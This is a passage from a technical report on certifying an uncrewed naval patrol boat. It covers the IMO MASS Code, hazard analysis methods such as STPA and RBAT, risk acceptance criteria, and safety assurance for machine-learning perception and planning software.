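| A crew member checks for fire before releasing the engine-room extinguisher | Automatic release after a heat detector and a camera both indicate fire; the supervisor can delay or cancel it |
| Liferaft for everyone aboard | No liferaft on uncrewed patrols; maintainers bring one when they go to sea |

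The IMO Code requires compliance with the COLREGs, so the lookout entry would have to describe another way of keeping a lookout. An administration could not use the table to exempt the boat from this duty.

British owners already record their tailoring, but the entries may be spread over several documents. A single table attached to the certificate would be much easier for a certifier or accident investigator to check, and a navy could adopt one with little effort.

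However, the table lists only *deviations*, so it omits rules that the ship complies with but that no longer make it safe. For example, a ship whose alarm sounds on an empty bridge still complies with the alarm rule. The certificate has a tick box for each chapter of Part III that the administration has applied because other rules were impracticable or insufficient, but it does not identify the insufficient rule. A navy that copied the table should add the rules that are met but insufficient.

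### Five steps to approval

The Code's approval process treats the ship as a whole and has five steps. In the first, *preliminary design development*, the owner or builder submits a concept of operations, outline design documents and a high-level risk assessment that identifies the functions most critical to safety. They also draft an approval basis, which contains the requirements the finished ship must meet. For the patrol boat, the certifier would learn at this step that it will travel at 20 knots among ferries at night.

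Most of the analysis happens during *preliminary design approval*. The owner assesses the risks of every function that autonomous or remote operation affects. The task allocation summary then shows which tasks people do and which systems do in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. Because it starts from tasks, it should include the engineer's detection of hot oil by smell. The owner also submits a plan for verifying and validating the systems and the ship, and the regulatory gap analysis, which links each deviation to the risk assessment that justifies it. IMO does not expect the gap analysis to cover every prescriptive rule yet. Its table of documents does not list the analysis again at any later step, although the certificate has to include the result, so an administration would be wise to insist on a final version.

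The third step is *testing, simulation and other verification*. Once individual systems have passed their tests, the administration can issue a provisional certificate that lets the ship operate in a stated area for a stated period during testing. The Code recommends model tests or simulations before full-scale testing, but simulation should not replace it.

At *final approval*, the administration checks that the components and earlier steps are consistent with each other. The owner submits a summary of why each alternative is equivalent to the rule it replaces, with a statement that the ship meets the approval basis. *Operation* is the last step, and the administration can attach conditions to it. If the concept of operations changes, the affected part of the risk assessment must be repeated. The steps can overlap, and the owner may revise the design documents several times.

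The process also addresses Baker and Balfour's complaint that APAC24's demonstrations lacked specific criteria. Under the IMO Code, the owner and the administration should start talking as early as possible and agree on the evaluation criteria and a plan for assessing them. The Code does not supply the criteria, so the two sides could still take months to agree, but they would do so before the demonstration.

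### What a navy can borrow

The MASS Code does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships used only for non-commercial purposes. Lawyers disagree over whether a vessel without a crew can be a warship, because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its crew and commanding officer. An uncrewed naval vessel is excluded either way, since it would still be a government ship. The patrol boat is also not a cargo ship, and it is far smaller than 500 gross tons. Below that size, IMO only encourages governments to apply the Code as far as practicable.

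A navy can still use the Code voluntarily, as a checklist for its own special features. It would have to replace the references to SOLAS with references to its foundation standard, such as the Naval Boat Code, and add whatever its military delta requires. The chapters on fire, connectivity and machinery need little other change, and neither does the requirement that a remote operations centre have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The safety argument for the patrol boat depends partly on its supervisor, so somebody should survey the screens, radio equipment and backup power that the supervisor relies on. The Code's requirements are well organised, but there is little evidence that they work because the Code has been in effect only since July.

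### A human master at degree 4

The rule on the master is the hardest part of the IMO Code for a navy to reuse. Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation, and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master can work from a remote operations centre and, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, keeps overall responsibility even when not aboard. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and each must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The software may draw up a voyage plan but should not be able to use it until the master approves it.

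This does not rule out degree 4. Software can make every decision on a passage while a master ashore watches, and the patrol boat's supervisor could be that master if the navy gave them the necessary authority and training. The Code sets no limit on how many ships one master may have. A navy could therefore propose that one person supervise several boats, although adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the approval.

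The conflict arises when nobody can reach the ship. The Code assumes that operation without any human interaction has limitations, so crew and operators should "always be able and prepared to take over". A ship whose operators are ashore needs a radio link for this. If a merchant ship loses the link, it can enter a fallback state, a predefined condition meant to keep it and others safe until the link returns. A warship would be of little use in a war if it stopped and waited whenever the link was down, because it may turn off its own transmitters to avoid being located, or an enemy may jam the link.

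Merchant shipping has less reason to object to the rule, because a shipowner with a good satellite link loses little by keeping a master in charge. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes the industry as moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to a more realistic range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. Kei argues that autonomy still relies on people, aboard or ashore.

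British naval practice is closer to the IMO's position than the Royal Navy's ambitions would suggest. Owners can apply for degree 4, but for now the Naval Authority still wants a coxswain watching over any vessel that could endanger other mariners. Practice will depart from the IMO's position when a navy wants to operate without that coxswain. The navy would then have to show that its ship is as safe as a conventional one even when nobody can intervene, and the MASS Code offers no method for showing this because it assumes that somebody always can. It would be sensible to keep the master for peacetime operations near other traffic, and to make a separate argument for the waters and circumstances in which the navy needs to operate without one.

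### From voluntary code to binding rules

The IMO plans to revise the Code based on experience before making it binding. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, work on the mandatory version starts in 2028, the IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

Before then there will be an "experience-building phase". The Maritime Safety Committee drafted a framework for it in May and left further work to its next session, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. IMO's invitation to that session is titled *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), so the framework was still a draft in early December 2026. The committee plans to re-establish its working group on autonomous ships at the session. The invitation does not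 list the MASS Code among the amendments to binding rules due for adoption.

Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* describes the phase as more like a stress test than a passive reporting exercise, and says the December session will probably discuss what data and types of evidence to collect. These choices will determine how much a navy can learn from the results. A navy would learn little from reports that a ship completed its voyages, and much more from reports of how often the master had to intervene, how long each intervention took, and which approved alternatives turned out worse than the crew they replaced.

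### Sorting the patrol boat's requirements

The patrol boat's builder has to do this analysis on a smaller scale, going through the code for the crewed version and deciding what happens to each requirement with nobody aboard. The main results might be as follows:

| Requirement on the crewed boat | Result for the uncrewed boat |
|---|---|
| Hull strength | Carries over unchanged |
| Crew escape routes and liferaft | Lose their purpose on uncrewed patrols |
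| Lookout | Needs a substitute |
| Firefighting | Needs a substitute |
| Noticing a faulty sensor (often no written requirement) | Needs a substitute |
| Protection from moving machinery and extinguishing gas | Returns whenever a maintainer boards |

*Hull strength* carries over because the sea puts the same loads on the hull at a given speed, whoever is steering. But a coxswain slows down in a steep sea, partly because the slamming hurts, and the structural calculations may depend on this. Software without a speed limit for rough water could drive the boat harder than a crew would tolerate. The IMO Code calls for a system that measures the ship's motions, raises an alert when they exceed set limits and can suggest another speed or course. With a similar system, or a table of maximum speeds by wave height in the decision engine, the builder can keep the original calculation.

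*Crew escape* is probably the easiest requirement to delete where it covers escape routes. The lack of a crew is not enough reason to delete the liferaft, though, because it can also help other people. Under the Code, the master must still assist people in distress when the law requires it, so the ship needs a plan for this. Any rescue equipment aboard must be safe to use without a crew. For example, if the patrol boat came across a capsized dinghy, it could stand by with its lights on, report the position and release a liferaft for the people in the water to climb into.

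Under Rule 5, the substitute for the *lookout* has to cover hearing as well as sight. It also has to do more than detect objects, because under the Code a navigation system should continuously analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. For example, a coxswain who sees a yacht's sail start to flap predicts that the yacht is probably about to turn.

For *firefighting*, a crew notices smoke, checks that there is a real fire, finds it, chooses how to fight it and watches whether it is going out. The IMO Code has requirements for all of these tasks, including that the means of confirming a fire should be independent of the means of detecting it. On the patrol boat, this would make a false alarm from one heat detector less likely to shut down the engines in front of a ferry. Under the Code, a fire confined to a compartment with no direct link to the control of the ship should not cause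 a loss of control. If the compartment has such a link, the ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state. The patrol boat has only one engine room, so it may have to enter a fallback state, perhaps anchoring or drifting with warning lights on.

*Noticing a faulty sensor* is the item that a clause-by-clause reading is most likely to miss. On the crewed boat, the coxswain noticed when the radar screen did not match the view through the window. The MASS Code requires accurate data in general terms, and the verification plan should cover incorrect inputs, but the navigation chapter has no expected performance for checking one sensor against another, so the builder would have to write that requirement. The software could, for example, compare the camera's bearing for each ferry with the bearings from radar and AIS. If the camera puts every ferry three degrees too far to the right,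 something has probably knocked its mount. This check only works when there are ferries nearby, and on a quiet night the first contact may be a kayak with no AIS and hardly any radar echo. The boat should therefore also check its camera against a fixed landmark, such as a lighthouse, before leaving harbour.

*Protection for people aboard* is needed again as soon as a maintainer steps onto the boat. Under the Code, neither people ashore nor the software should be able to start machinery while an authorised person is working on it. A lockable switch beside the engine-room hatch would prevent this. Maintainers should also be able to isolate the fire-extinguishing system before they go in, and the system should give a warning before it releases anything. Isolating that system leaves the engine room unprotected while somebody may be using hot tools there, so the builder should also restore the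 crewed boat's portable fire extinguisher by the door.

More requirements apply if the maintainer stays aboard for a run at sea. Under the IMO Code, the master should be physically on the ship whenever "crew or persons" are on board. Read literally, this means a technician could not go out for an hour to trace a vibration without a master aboard. The rule would also cover people the ship has just rescued, but the chapter on rescue provides for them to communicate with the operations centre ashore and doesn't mention a master joining them. A navy that borrows the rule should specify which people it covers. Engineers will probably be aboard on the patrol boat's first day of trials, so the builder has to provide space for a liferaft, an escape hatch and a seat for whoever is in command.

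## What hazard analysis finds, and how safe is safe enough

Reading a code clause by clause shows where it relied on a person, but is a poor way to find accidents that its writers did not foresee, such as an automatic fire extinguisher stopping the patrol boat's engines in front of a ferry. To find those, engineers list the ways the boat could hurt someone, work back to the causes, and decide whether they have done enough about each one.

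### The hazard log without a crew

British naval teams record the results of hazard analysis in a *hazard log*. Baker and Balfour describe how a panel of qualified people goes through a system, identifies every credible event that could cause harm, and grades the resulting accidents on a standard matrix. The panel can draw each hazard as a bow-tie diagram, with the hazard in the middle (for example, "another craft is inside the patrol boat's stopping distance"), its causes on the left, and the possible accidents on the right. Safeguards on the left make the hazard less likely to arise, and those on the right make an accident less likely or less severe once the hazard has arisen.

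With no crew aboard, the only people a collision can hurt are third parties, such as a family on a yacht. The crewed boat endangered them too, but Baker and Balfour report that nobody scrutinised this risk when panels examined crewed operations. The crewed boat's hazard log therefore has no figure to carry over, and the panel assessing the uncrewed boat has to assess the risk from scratch. It also has to review many of the hazards again for each degree of autonomy.

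Military drones offer a model for the argument about third parties, whoever has to make it. Baker and Balfour say the risk to people near a drone depends on its mass, size and speed, the quality of training, and exposure, meaning how many people are at risk and for how long. Exposure to the patrol boat would be high on a Saturday afternoon in August, when the approaches are full of yachts, and almost nil at 3 a.m. in January. Scheduling patrols for quiet times could therefore reduce the risk without any change to the software.

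The causes on the left change as well. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, cite European accident data for 2014 to 2021 in which human action made up 68.3 per cent of contributing factors. The data leave out accidents that crews prevented, and Rajabally and Wylie expect the new technology to bring many poorly understood causes of its own, so removing the crew would not necessarily remove two thirds of the accidents. Software faults are also human errors, but people make them ashore, perhaps years earlier, at any stage from writing the requirements to writing the code.

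Rajabally and Wylie also borrow from self-driving cars the idea of *functional insufficiency*, in which every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera system might never have been trained on paddleboards. Engineers who examine how each component could fail will miss this problem, because no component has failed.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

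Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems that depend on software. Analysts treat the system as a set of control loops and look for ways control could be inadequate. According to *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), STPA resembles fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace an accident back through combinations of failures. But it covers a broader set of scenarios, including some in which nothing fails but the parts interact badly.

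Suppose the patrol boat's radar receiver has slowly lost sensitivity over a winter and now needs an echo sixteen times as strong as before. An echo weakens with roughly the fourth power of distance, so the radar's detection range has halved. Ferries still show up miles away, and the self-test checks only that the set is transmitting and receiving, so no alarm sounds. But a kayak that used to appear at 300 metres now appears at 150, and at 20 knots the boat needs about 171 metres to confirm a contact and stop. If the cameras miss an unlit kayak on a dark night, the boat will now hit it, whereas before it would have stopped about 130 metres away.

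The analysts begin with the unacceptable *losses*, here death or injury to people on other craft. They then name the hazard that leads to this loss, which is another craft inside the boat's stopping distance.

Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The supervisor ashore can command the decision engine, which controls the engines and rudder. Radar, cameras and AIS send data to the decision engine. The supervisor's screen shows the same radar picture, so a radar fault that hides a kayak from the software also hides it from the supervisor. The diagram should also include the maintainers, because they control the radar's condition but get no information about its sensitivity unless somebody measures it.

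The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes how analysts check whether it would be hazardous to give a command, not to give it, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. They also check for commands that come at the wrong moment. For the command "slow down", the patrol boat's list might include these:

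| Way the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The boat keeps doing 20 knots towards a kayak |
| Given | The boat brakes sharply just ahead of a ferry that is following it |
| Given too late | The boat starts to slow when the kayak is 100 metres away |
| Ended too soon | The kayak's weak echo drops out for a few sweeps and the boat speeds up again |

Finally, the analysts write *scenarios* explaining how each of these could happen. In one, the boat fails to slow down because the picture supplied to the decision engine shows clear water ahead. The engine responds correctly to that picture, and the supervisor has no reason to step in. The most useful remedy may therefore lie outside the decision engine. Before each patrol, the boat could measure the echo from a harbour buoy and compare it with earlier measurements. If the echo was too weak, the boat would have to stay below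 12 knots at night, a speed from which it could stop in well under 100 metres.

An enemy jamming the radar might produce the same empty picture, so safety and security analysts have reason to work together. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applies a security version of STPA to a ship's ballast controls and uses the control loops to look for design changes that would make the ship less vulnerable. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists a combined safety and security analysis of autonomous ships using STPA, and an evaluation of how effective the method is for them.

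### The Risk Based Assessment Tool

STPA produces scenarios and safety requirements, but it does not rank risks. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) wanted a method that did, because without specific rules each flag state might interpret safety differently. In 2020 EMSA hired DNV to develop the Risk Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. In 2023 a draft of the European Union's *Union submission to the 107th session* of the IMO's safety committee proposed RBAT as a method for the MASS Code.

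Risk is normally the probability of an event combined with its consequences, but DNV dropped probability from RBAT. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) explains that many of the risks would come from software, whose failures are inherently difficult to predict. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a worn bearing from thousands of similar bearings, but a programming error is usually in the system from the first day and stays hidden until the right circumstances occur. RBAT therefore grades each scenario by the severity of the worst outcome, the effectiveness of the measures against it, and the boat's exposure to the conditions that make it possible.

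The current version has 19 steps in five parts, which *RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail. In the first part, analysts break the ship's mission into phases, operations, functions and control actions, until a single person or system is responsible for each action. For the patrol boat, one branch might run from "patrol the approaches" through "keep a lookout" to "detect small craft", which the sensor system does.

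The second part is the hazard analysis. For each function, analysts combine eight guidewords, such as "not provided", "too much/too little" and "stops too soon", with six kinds of cause, from random hardware failures to deliberate attacks. They can merge any of the 48 combinations that amount to the same scenario. The weak radar would come under "too little".

The analysts then identify the *enabling conditions*, without which there can be no accident. For the radar, these are darkness and a small craft nearby. Exposure is medium if these conditions are present for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time in that phase, and high if they are present for more than 10 per cent. The analysts also record any restrictions, such as a speed limit, and decide on the worst credible outcome if nothing intervenes. If two people are in the kayak, the outcome is "catastrophic", the top grade, which means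 more than one death.

This can produce an unexpected ranking. In an example from Kvinnesland and colleagues, a ship manoeuvres in a harbour at less than 5 knots. At that speed, hitting another ship would at worst cause injuries, but hitting a rowing boat or small sailing boat could kill several people. Small craft also may not show up on radar, so fewer safeguards work. Collisions with kayaks may therefore carry a greater remaining risk than collisions with ships, even though the ship meets kayaks less often.

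The third part, mitigation, is the strictest. A system's own ability to detect and recover from faults is graded "moderate" at best, because the fault may also disable the self-check. One independent measure that works whatever the cause raises the grade to "medium", a second raises it to "high", and so on up to "extremely high" for four. An independent measure must also be able to detect the problem without an alarm from the failed system.

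The patrol boat's builder might propose four measures against the weak radar. Most of them would earn no credit:

- *The supervisor watches the radar picture.* The picture comes from the faulty radar, so this is not independent.
- *Software looks for kayaks in the camera images.* This is independent of the radar, but the ordinary cameras may not see an unlit kayak at night.
- *The supervisor watches the camera images.* This has the same weakness, and it relies on the same cameras.
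- *The supervisor presses the emergency stop.* The stop works perfectly, but nobody knows that it is time to press it.

Kvinnesland and colleagues illustrate the last point with a chain of eight fallbacks, running from an evasive manoeuvre by the software to an emergency shutdown of the thrusters. If the ship is under control but heading for something nobody has noticed, the later fallbacks do not reduce the risk. Analysts may credit only as many measures as there are independent ways to detect the problem. A thermal camera with its own processor might give the patrol boat one such measure, and a second radar of a different type might give it another.

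The fourth part combines the three factors in a matrix with three risk bands. The owner must reduce a high risk whatever the cost. A medium risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means the owner must reduce it further unless the cost would be disproportionate to the benefit. A low risk needs no further work. The fifth part covers what to do about the results. Medium is a common result because a ship has a limited number of independent safeguards. Kvinnesland and colleagues then suggest comparing the scenario with the same problem on a ship with a normal crew. If the two are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable.

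RBAT also helps to test whether one person can supervise several boats, a question the MASS Code leaves open. A *passive* supervisor responds to alarms, while an *active* one watches continuously. Only an active supervisor has much chance of noticing a problem that sets off no alarm. If two boats enter harbour together and both need active supervision, one person can no longer provide it, and any measure that depends on it may no longer count as a safeguard in the analysis. The navy could stagger the arrivals or add a second supervisor.

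### What the trials of RBAT showed

In EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), DNV tried the method on three invented fleets: three uncrewed cargo ships, ten small uncrewed passenger ferries, and three larger ferries with people on the bridge and remotely controlled machinery. DNV's own specialists worked through the cases in workshops. They concluded that RBAT could identify the main problems of such ships, but they had to adjust it to distinguish properly between levels of risk.

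This is reasonable evidence that specialists can use the method, but weak evidence that it finds the hazards that matter, because DNV was testing its own work and the ships did not exist. The tests also left out uncrewed surface vessels, the category that includes the patrol boat. Eight of the 47 autonomy projects DNV first looked at involved such vessels, and it excluded them because they were small and simple compared with the ships that administrations and class societies regulate. The patrol boat has simpler machinery than a car ferry, but the traffic around it is no simpler.

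DNV has since used RBAT in real projects. In *RBAT Part 3 Method development*, Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025) list as a strength that the method doesn't require estimates of how often something fails, but they report that the mitigation analysis was the most challenging part. Judging whether safeguards are independent seems to have replaced much of the difficulty of estimating probabilities. This is still progress, because a reviewer can use a wiring diagram to check whether two cameras share a processor, but has no similar way to check a guessed failure rate.

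### Would another team find the same hazards?

Floris Goerlandt, who holds a research chair in maritime risk management at Dalhousie University, criticised the September 2024 draft of the MASS Code in an article for Centrum Balticum. The draft called for "suitable, recognized, and appropriate risk assessment techniques" but gave little guidance on which ones suit autonomous ships. Goerlandt considers several common techniques unsuitable, including fault trees, HAZOP (in which a team applies guidewords to a design) and FMEA (in which it lists the ways each component can fail). These treat an accident as a chain of events, whereas an autonomous ship involves many organisations and feedback loops. Goerlandt prefers methods such as STPA and says research suggests they find more hazards.

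The European research project AUTOSHIP reached a different conclusion. Rajabally and Wylie report that it compared eleven methods and chose a conventional hazard identification exercise, partly because teams can use it at any stage of the design. They also note that RBAT's guidewords resemble those of HAZOP, even though Hoem and Kvinnesland describe RBAT as system-theoretic. Finding more hazards does not prove that a method is better. One team may list "radar too weak", "radar misses kayak" and "kayak seen too late" as three hazards where another lists one, and nobody has a complete list to check them against.

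Goerlandt's other, more serious objection is that hazard analysis can give false assurance, in which everyone believes that an assessment has dealt with the risks when it has not. Research suggests that different teams using different techniques can find quite different hazards and give the same hazard different ratings. The draft Code contained little about the quality of the analysis beyond a tentative line that people with relevant expertise should do it. The only conclusive test would be to wait and see which accidents happen, but even a clean record would not prove the analysts right, because serious accidents are rare and a good analysis prevents some of those it predicts.

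Defenders of these methods have a partial reply. RBAT provides lists of functions and mission phases, so a team is less likely to forget one. Kvinnesland and colleagues also want teams to write down their assumptions and treat them as safety requirements. If an analysis relies on the thermal camera because it has its own processor, writing this down lets a reviewer check it and lets a later designer who wants to merge the two processors see what would be lost. Goerlandt recommends existing quality tests for risk analyses, such as one from the Society for Risk Analysis.

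None of this guarantees that anyone thought of the weak radar. For a boat that will do 20 knots among ferries, it would be worth paying a second team to repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's results. If the second team found many serious hazards that the first had missed, the certifier would know that neither list was close to complete. If the lists agreed, that would be somewhat reassuring, though people with similar training can overlook the same things.

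### As good as which mariner?

Even a complete list of hazards would not show how much risk to accept, and some methods leave that decision to others. For example, according to Rajabally and Wylie, the classification society Bureau Veritas adds a frequency score to a severity score but lets the ship's administration decide which totals are acceptable.

Oliver points out that the often-stated expectation that an autonomous ship be "at least as good as a mariner" leaves much open. An officer of the watch trains for about three years and then goes to sea with more experienced officers, a chief officer and a master aboard. The chief officer or master usually takes over the navigation in complex waters. The software is therefore really expected to be as good as a master, which Oliver calls "almost impossible to measure". Masters are not a fixed standard either, because nobody retests their ability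 to apply the COLREGs once they have their certificate. The Royal Navy does regularly test its watchkeepers on these rules. Software could probably pass such a test, but it must also detect another vessel, such as a kayak, before it can apply the rules to it.

The MASS Code's comparison with a conventional ship is better because it includes the second person keeping watch on the bridge and the engineer below. Ships also have accident records. Oliver cites European figures showing that collisions made up 21 per cent of incidents from 2014 to 2022 and that the largest number of incidents happened in internal waters. But these figures only show how the accidents were distributed. To find out how safe a conventional ship is, an analyst also needs to know how many hours ships spent in those waters, or how many other vessels they met, without an accident.

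An overall average could also hide an unfair result. The patrol boat's software does not get tired, so it might hit fewer ferries than a crew would, but it might also hit more kayaks. Total deaths could stay the same while people in kayaks were worse off. The comparison should therefore be separate for each kind of craft the boat is likely to meet.

Rajabally and Wylie observe that equivalence to a human is potentially less demanding than the ALARP test engineers are used to. Suppose the patrol boat is already as safe as its crewed version, and a £20,000 thermal camera would prevent a third of its remaining collisions at night. The builder could leave the camera out under a pure equivalence test, but would have to fit it under ALARP unless the cost was disproportionate. ALARP is not enough by itself, though, because a builder might take every reasonable measure and still have a boat less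 safe than one with a coxswain. It makes sense to apply both tests, with equivalence as the minimum and ALARP for improvements beyond it.

### One in a million of what?

Oliver would rather use the risk matrix that the Ministry of Defence already applies to its ships. Once validated simulation has provided a likelihood of collision, the navy can look up that likelihood and the severity on the matrix. In Oliver's example, a collision occurs "1x10-6 times", or one in a million, and kills between one and ten people. The matrix used by the ministry's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment & Support, classes this as a Category C risk, which is tolerable if it is ALARP.

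This is a sensible approach because it puts autonomous boats on the same scale as everything else the navy operates. But the figure has no unit of exposure. Oliver does mention a system that might fail one in a million times "in a lifetime" when explaining such matrices, but does not say whether the collision figure is also per lifetime, or per year, per hour or per encounter. The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose the patrol boat spends 16 hours a day at sea on 250 days a year, has 20 encounters a day with other craft, and serves for 20 years. The navy buys ten of them:

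| One collision in a million ... | Average time between collisions for one boat | Expected collisions for ten boats over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| encounters | 200 years | 1 |
| hours at sea | 250 years | 0.8 |
| boat-years | 1 million years | 0.0002 |
| boat lifetimes | 20 million years | 0.00001 |

On the first reading, the navy should expect to kill somebody with these boats. On the last, it can practically forget about collisions.

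The unit can also change the risk category. RBAT includes a conventional matrix, with probabilities per year, for cases where analysts can estimate them. The matrix is meant for unsafe conditions rather than collisions, so applying it to collisions is only a rough illustration. A collision that killed two or more people would be a high risk at one in 200 years, and the navy would have to reduce that risk whatever the cost. At one in a million years, it would be a medium risk. The number of deaths also matters, because RBAT grades one death as less severe than two, while Oliver's example puts one to ten deaths in the same grade.

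A matrix also grades one hazard at a time. If the panel splits "collision" into twenty hazards, such as "collision due to weak radar" and "collision due to slow steering", each might be tolerable while the total risk is twenty times as high. A navy that wants to use Oliver's approach should therefore set a limit on fatal collisions from all causes, per boat per year, and work out what this means for the whole fleet.

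### A stricter standard for uncrewed boats?

Baker and Balfour have more reasons to suspect that distrust makes certifiers stricter with uncrewed boats. They point out that engineers accept concessions on crewed ships, which may be safe without complying with every rule. They also think navies have become generally more averse to risk, partly because an accident now damages their reputation. If an experimental boat has nobody aboard and operates in a controlled area, the boat may be the only loss in an accident, so Baker and Balfour would allow more risk there and learn from the mistakes.

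Baker and Balfour also argue that precautions can create risks. APAC24 is meant to keep people out of danger, but when it runs under remote control with people aboard, its procedures require one person to be there to press the emergency stop and a second in case the first is hurt or falls overboard. Baker and Balfour cite research suggesting that people who supervise a system instead of operating it get less practice and may become complacent, so they may intervene poorly.

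There are also good reasons for strictness besides the shortage of experience with such software. Rajabally and Wylie point out that the crew of a conventional ship usually deals with unforeseen problems. An uncrewed boat is less able to do so. The same software may also run on every boat in the fleet, so one bad update could endanger the people near all ten boats, whereas a careless coxswain endangers only those near one.

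Who bears the risk also matters. Sailors know the dangers of their job, and the navy trains and pays them for it, but the people in the kayak never agreed to any risk. Removing the patrol boat's crew of four may reduce the total risk even if the boat becomes slightly more dangerous to others. A certifier should not accept this as a justification, because it makes sailors safer by putting the public at greater risk.

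These reasons justify more evidence, but not a rule that kayakers must be safer near an uncrewed boat than near a crewed one. Baker and Balfour's best example is therefore the one about third parties, because APAC24's team had to answer a question that nobody had asked about crewed boats. The question was fair, and the remedy is to ask it about crewed boats too. The navy could run the same hazard analysis on the crewed version of the patrol boat, in the same waters and with the same kayaks. Without a figure for the crewed boat, a certifier cannot tell whether the uncrewed one is equivalent, or whether it is being held to a stricter standard.

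## How an AI decision engine can be assured

Suppose the navy has set a limit on fatal collisions from all causes. The patrol boat's builder has to show that the decision engine will help keep the boat within that limit. Two parts of the engine learned their behaviour from data. A neural network finds other craft in the camera images, and a planner uses these detections, radar and AIS to choose a course and speed. Engineers know how to assure software that people write line by line, but their methods rely on things a learned component does not have. For the planner, the best workaround is to put a simpler program between it and the engines and rudder, so that less depends on the planner's choices. The network is harder to assure because the simpler program also relies on it to find craft such as kayaks.

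### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Assurance usually starts with IEC 61508, an international standard for *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on electrical and electronic systems working correctly. Engineers identify the hazards and define safety functions, such as an emergency stop, to control them. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much risk it has to remove. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and SIL 3 less than one in ten million.

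Developers can rarely measure such low rates for software, so the standard focuses on how the software is developed. Developers have to write a specification, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the result, with stricter methods at higher levels. This approach suits the patrol boat's emergency stop. An engineer can write the requirement "shut off the automation if no radio signal arrives for ten seconds", find the lines of code that implement it, and disconnect the aerial to test them.

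Nobody can write a similar requirement for recognising a kayak, because nobody can describe every kayak in terms of pixels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification. (The Bureau of Indian Standards published the identical text in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*.) *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) makes the same point and adds that machine learning is useful for the tasks that ordinary programming handles badly.

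Learned behaviour is also hard to fix one piece at a time. Suppose the network misses paddleboards, so the builder adds 5,000 pictures of them and retrains it. The new version detects paddleboards but now misses some kayaks. In conventional software, engineers usually design safety measures that don't interfere with each other and check each one separately. TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can weaken the protection against another.

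Testing cannot make up for the missing specification by covering every input, because there are too many. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that use Machine Learning* (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019), a study for the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, gives the example of a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Most of them are meaningless noise, so the study suggests covering the things a system can encounter, such as types of object, lighting, weather and dirt on the lens. This is much more manageable, although nobody can list every kind of weather or dirt.

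They also contrast the failure rates in safety cases, from one in 100,000 hours to one in a billion, with AI systems that are 95 to 99 per cent accurate. The comparison is rough because accuracy is measured per image, not per hour. At ten images a second, a network with 99 per cent accuracy gets 360 images wrong every hour, but most of these errors may be harmless because the network detects the kayak again a tenth of a second later. The dangerous errors are those that persist. If low sun hides the kayak in one image, it will probably hide it in the next fifty. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network detects rare objects. If 10 out of 1,000 test images contain a kayak, a network that never reports one is 99 per cent accurate.

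*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that these are all functional insufficiencies, for which car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448. AI also seems more unpredictable than it is. TR 5469 points out that the algorithm itself is deterministic, though engineers often call AI non-deterministic. A network that has stopped learning normally gives the same answer to the same image. But a slightly different image can produce a very different answer, and the boat will never see exactly the same image twice.

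### Usage levels and technology classes

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, propose keeping IEC 61508 and extending it with TR 5469. Groom previously dealt with these vessels as Defence Maritime Regulator. Hazard analysis and safety targets would stay the same, but developers would build and check the AI parts differently, with a rigour that depends on the SIL and two further labels.

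The first label is the *usage level*, which describes what the AI is allowed to do. These are the levels that matter most aboard a vessel:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make decisions automatically | The planner turns away from a ferry without asking anyone |
| A2 | Part of a safety function, but cannot make decisions automatically | The planner proposes a turn and the supervisor approves it |
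| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Route software sends the boat through busier water, so it has to avoid more collisions |

TR 5469 has other levels for AI that developers use only while building a system and for AI that is so well separated that it cannot affect a safety function.

The second label is the *technology class*, which describes how far known methods can assure the AI. For Class 1, existing safety standards are enough, as with a program that follows fixed rules. For Class 2, existing standards cover part of the problem, and developers can find additional methods for the rest. For Class 3, no known set of methods is sufficient. Barker and colleagues give the example of a controller that keeps learning by trial and error in open waters.

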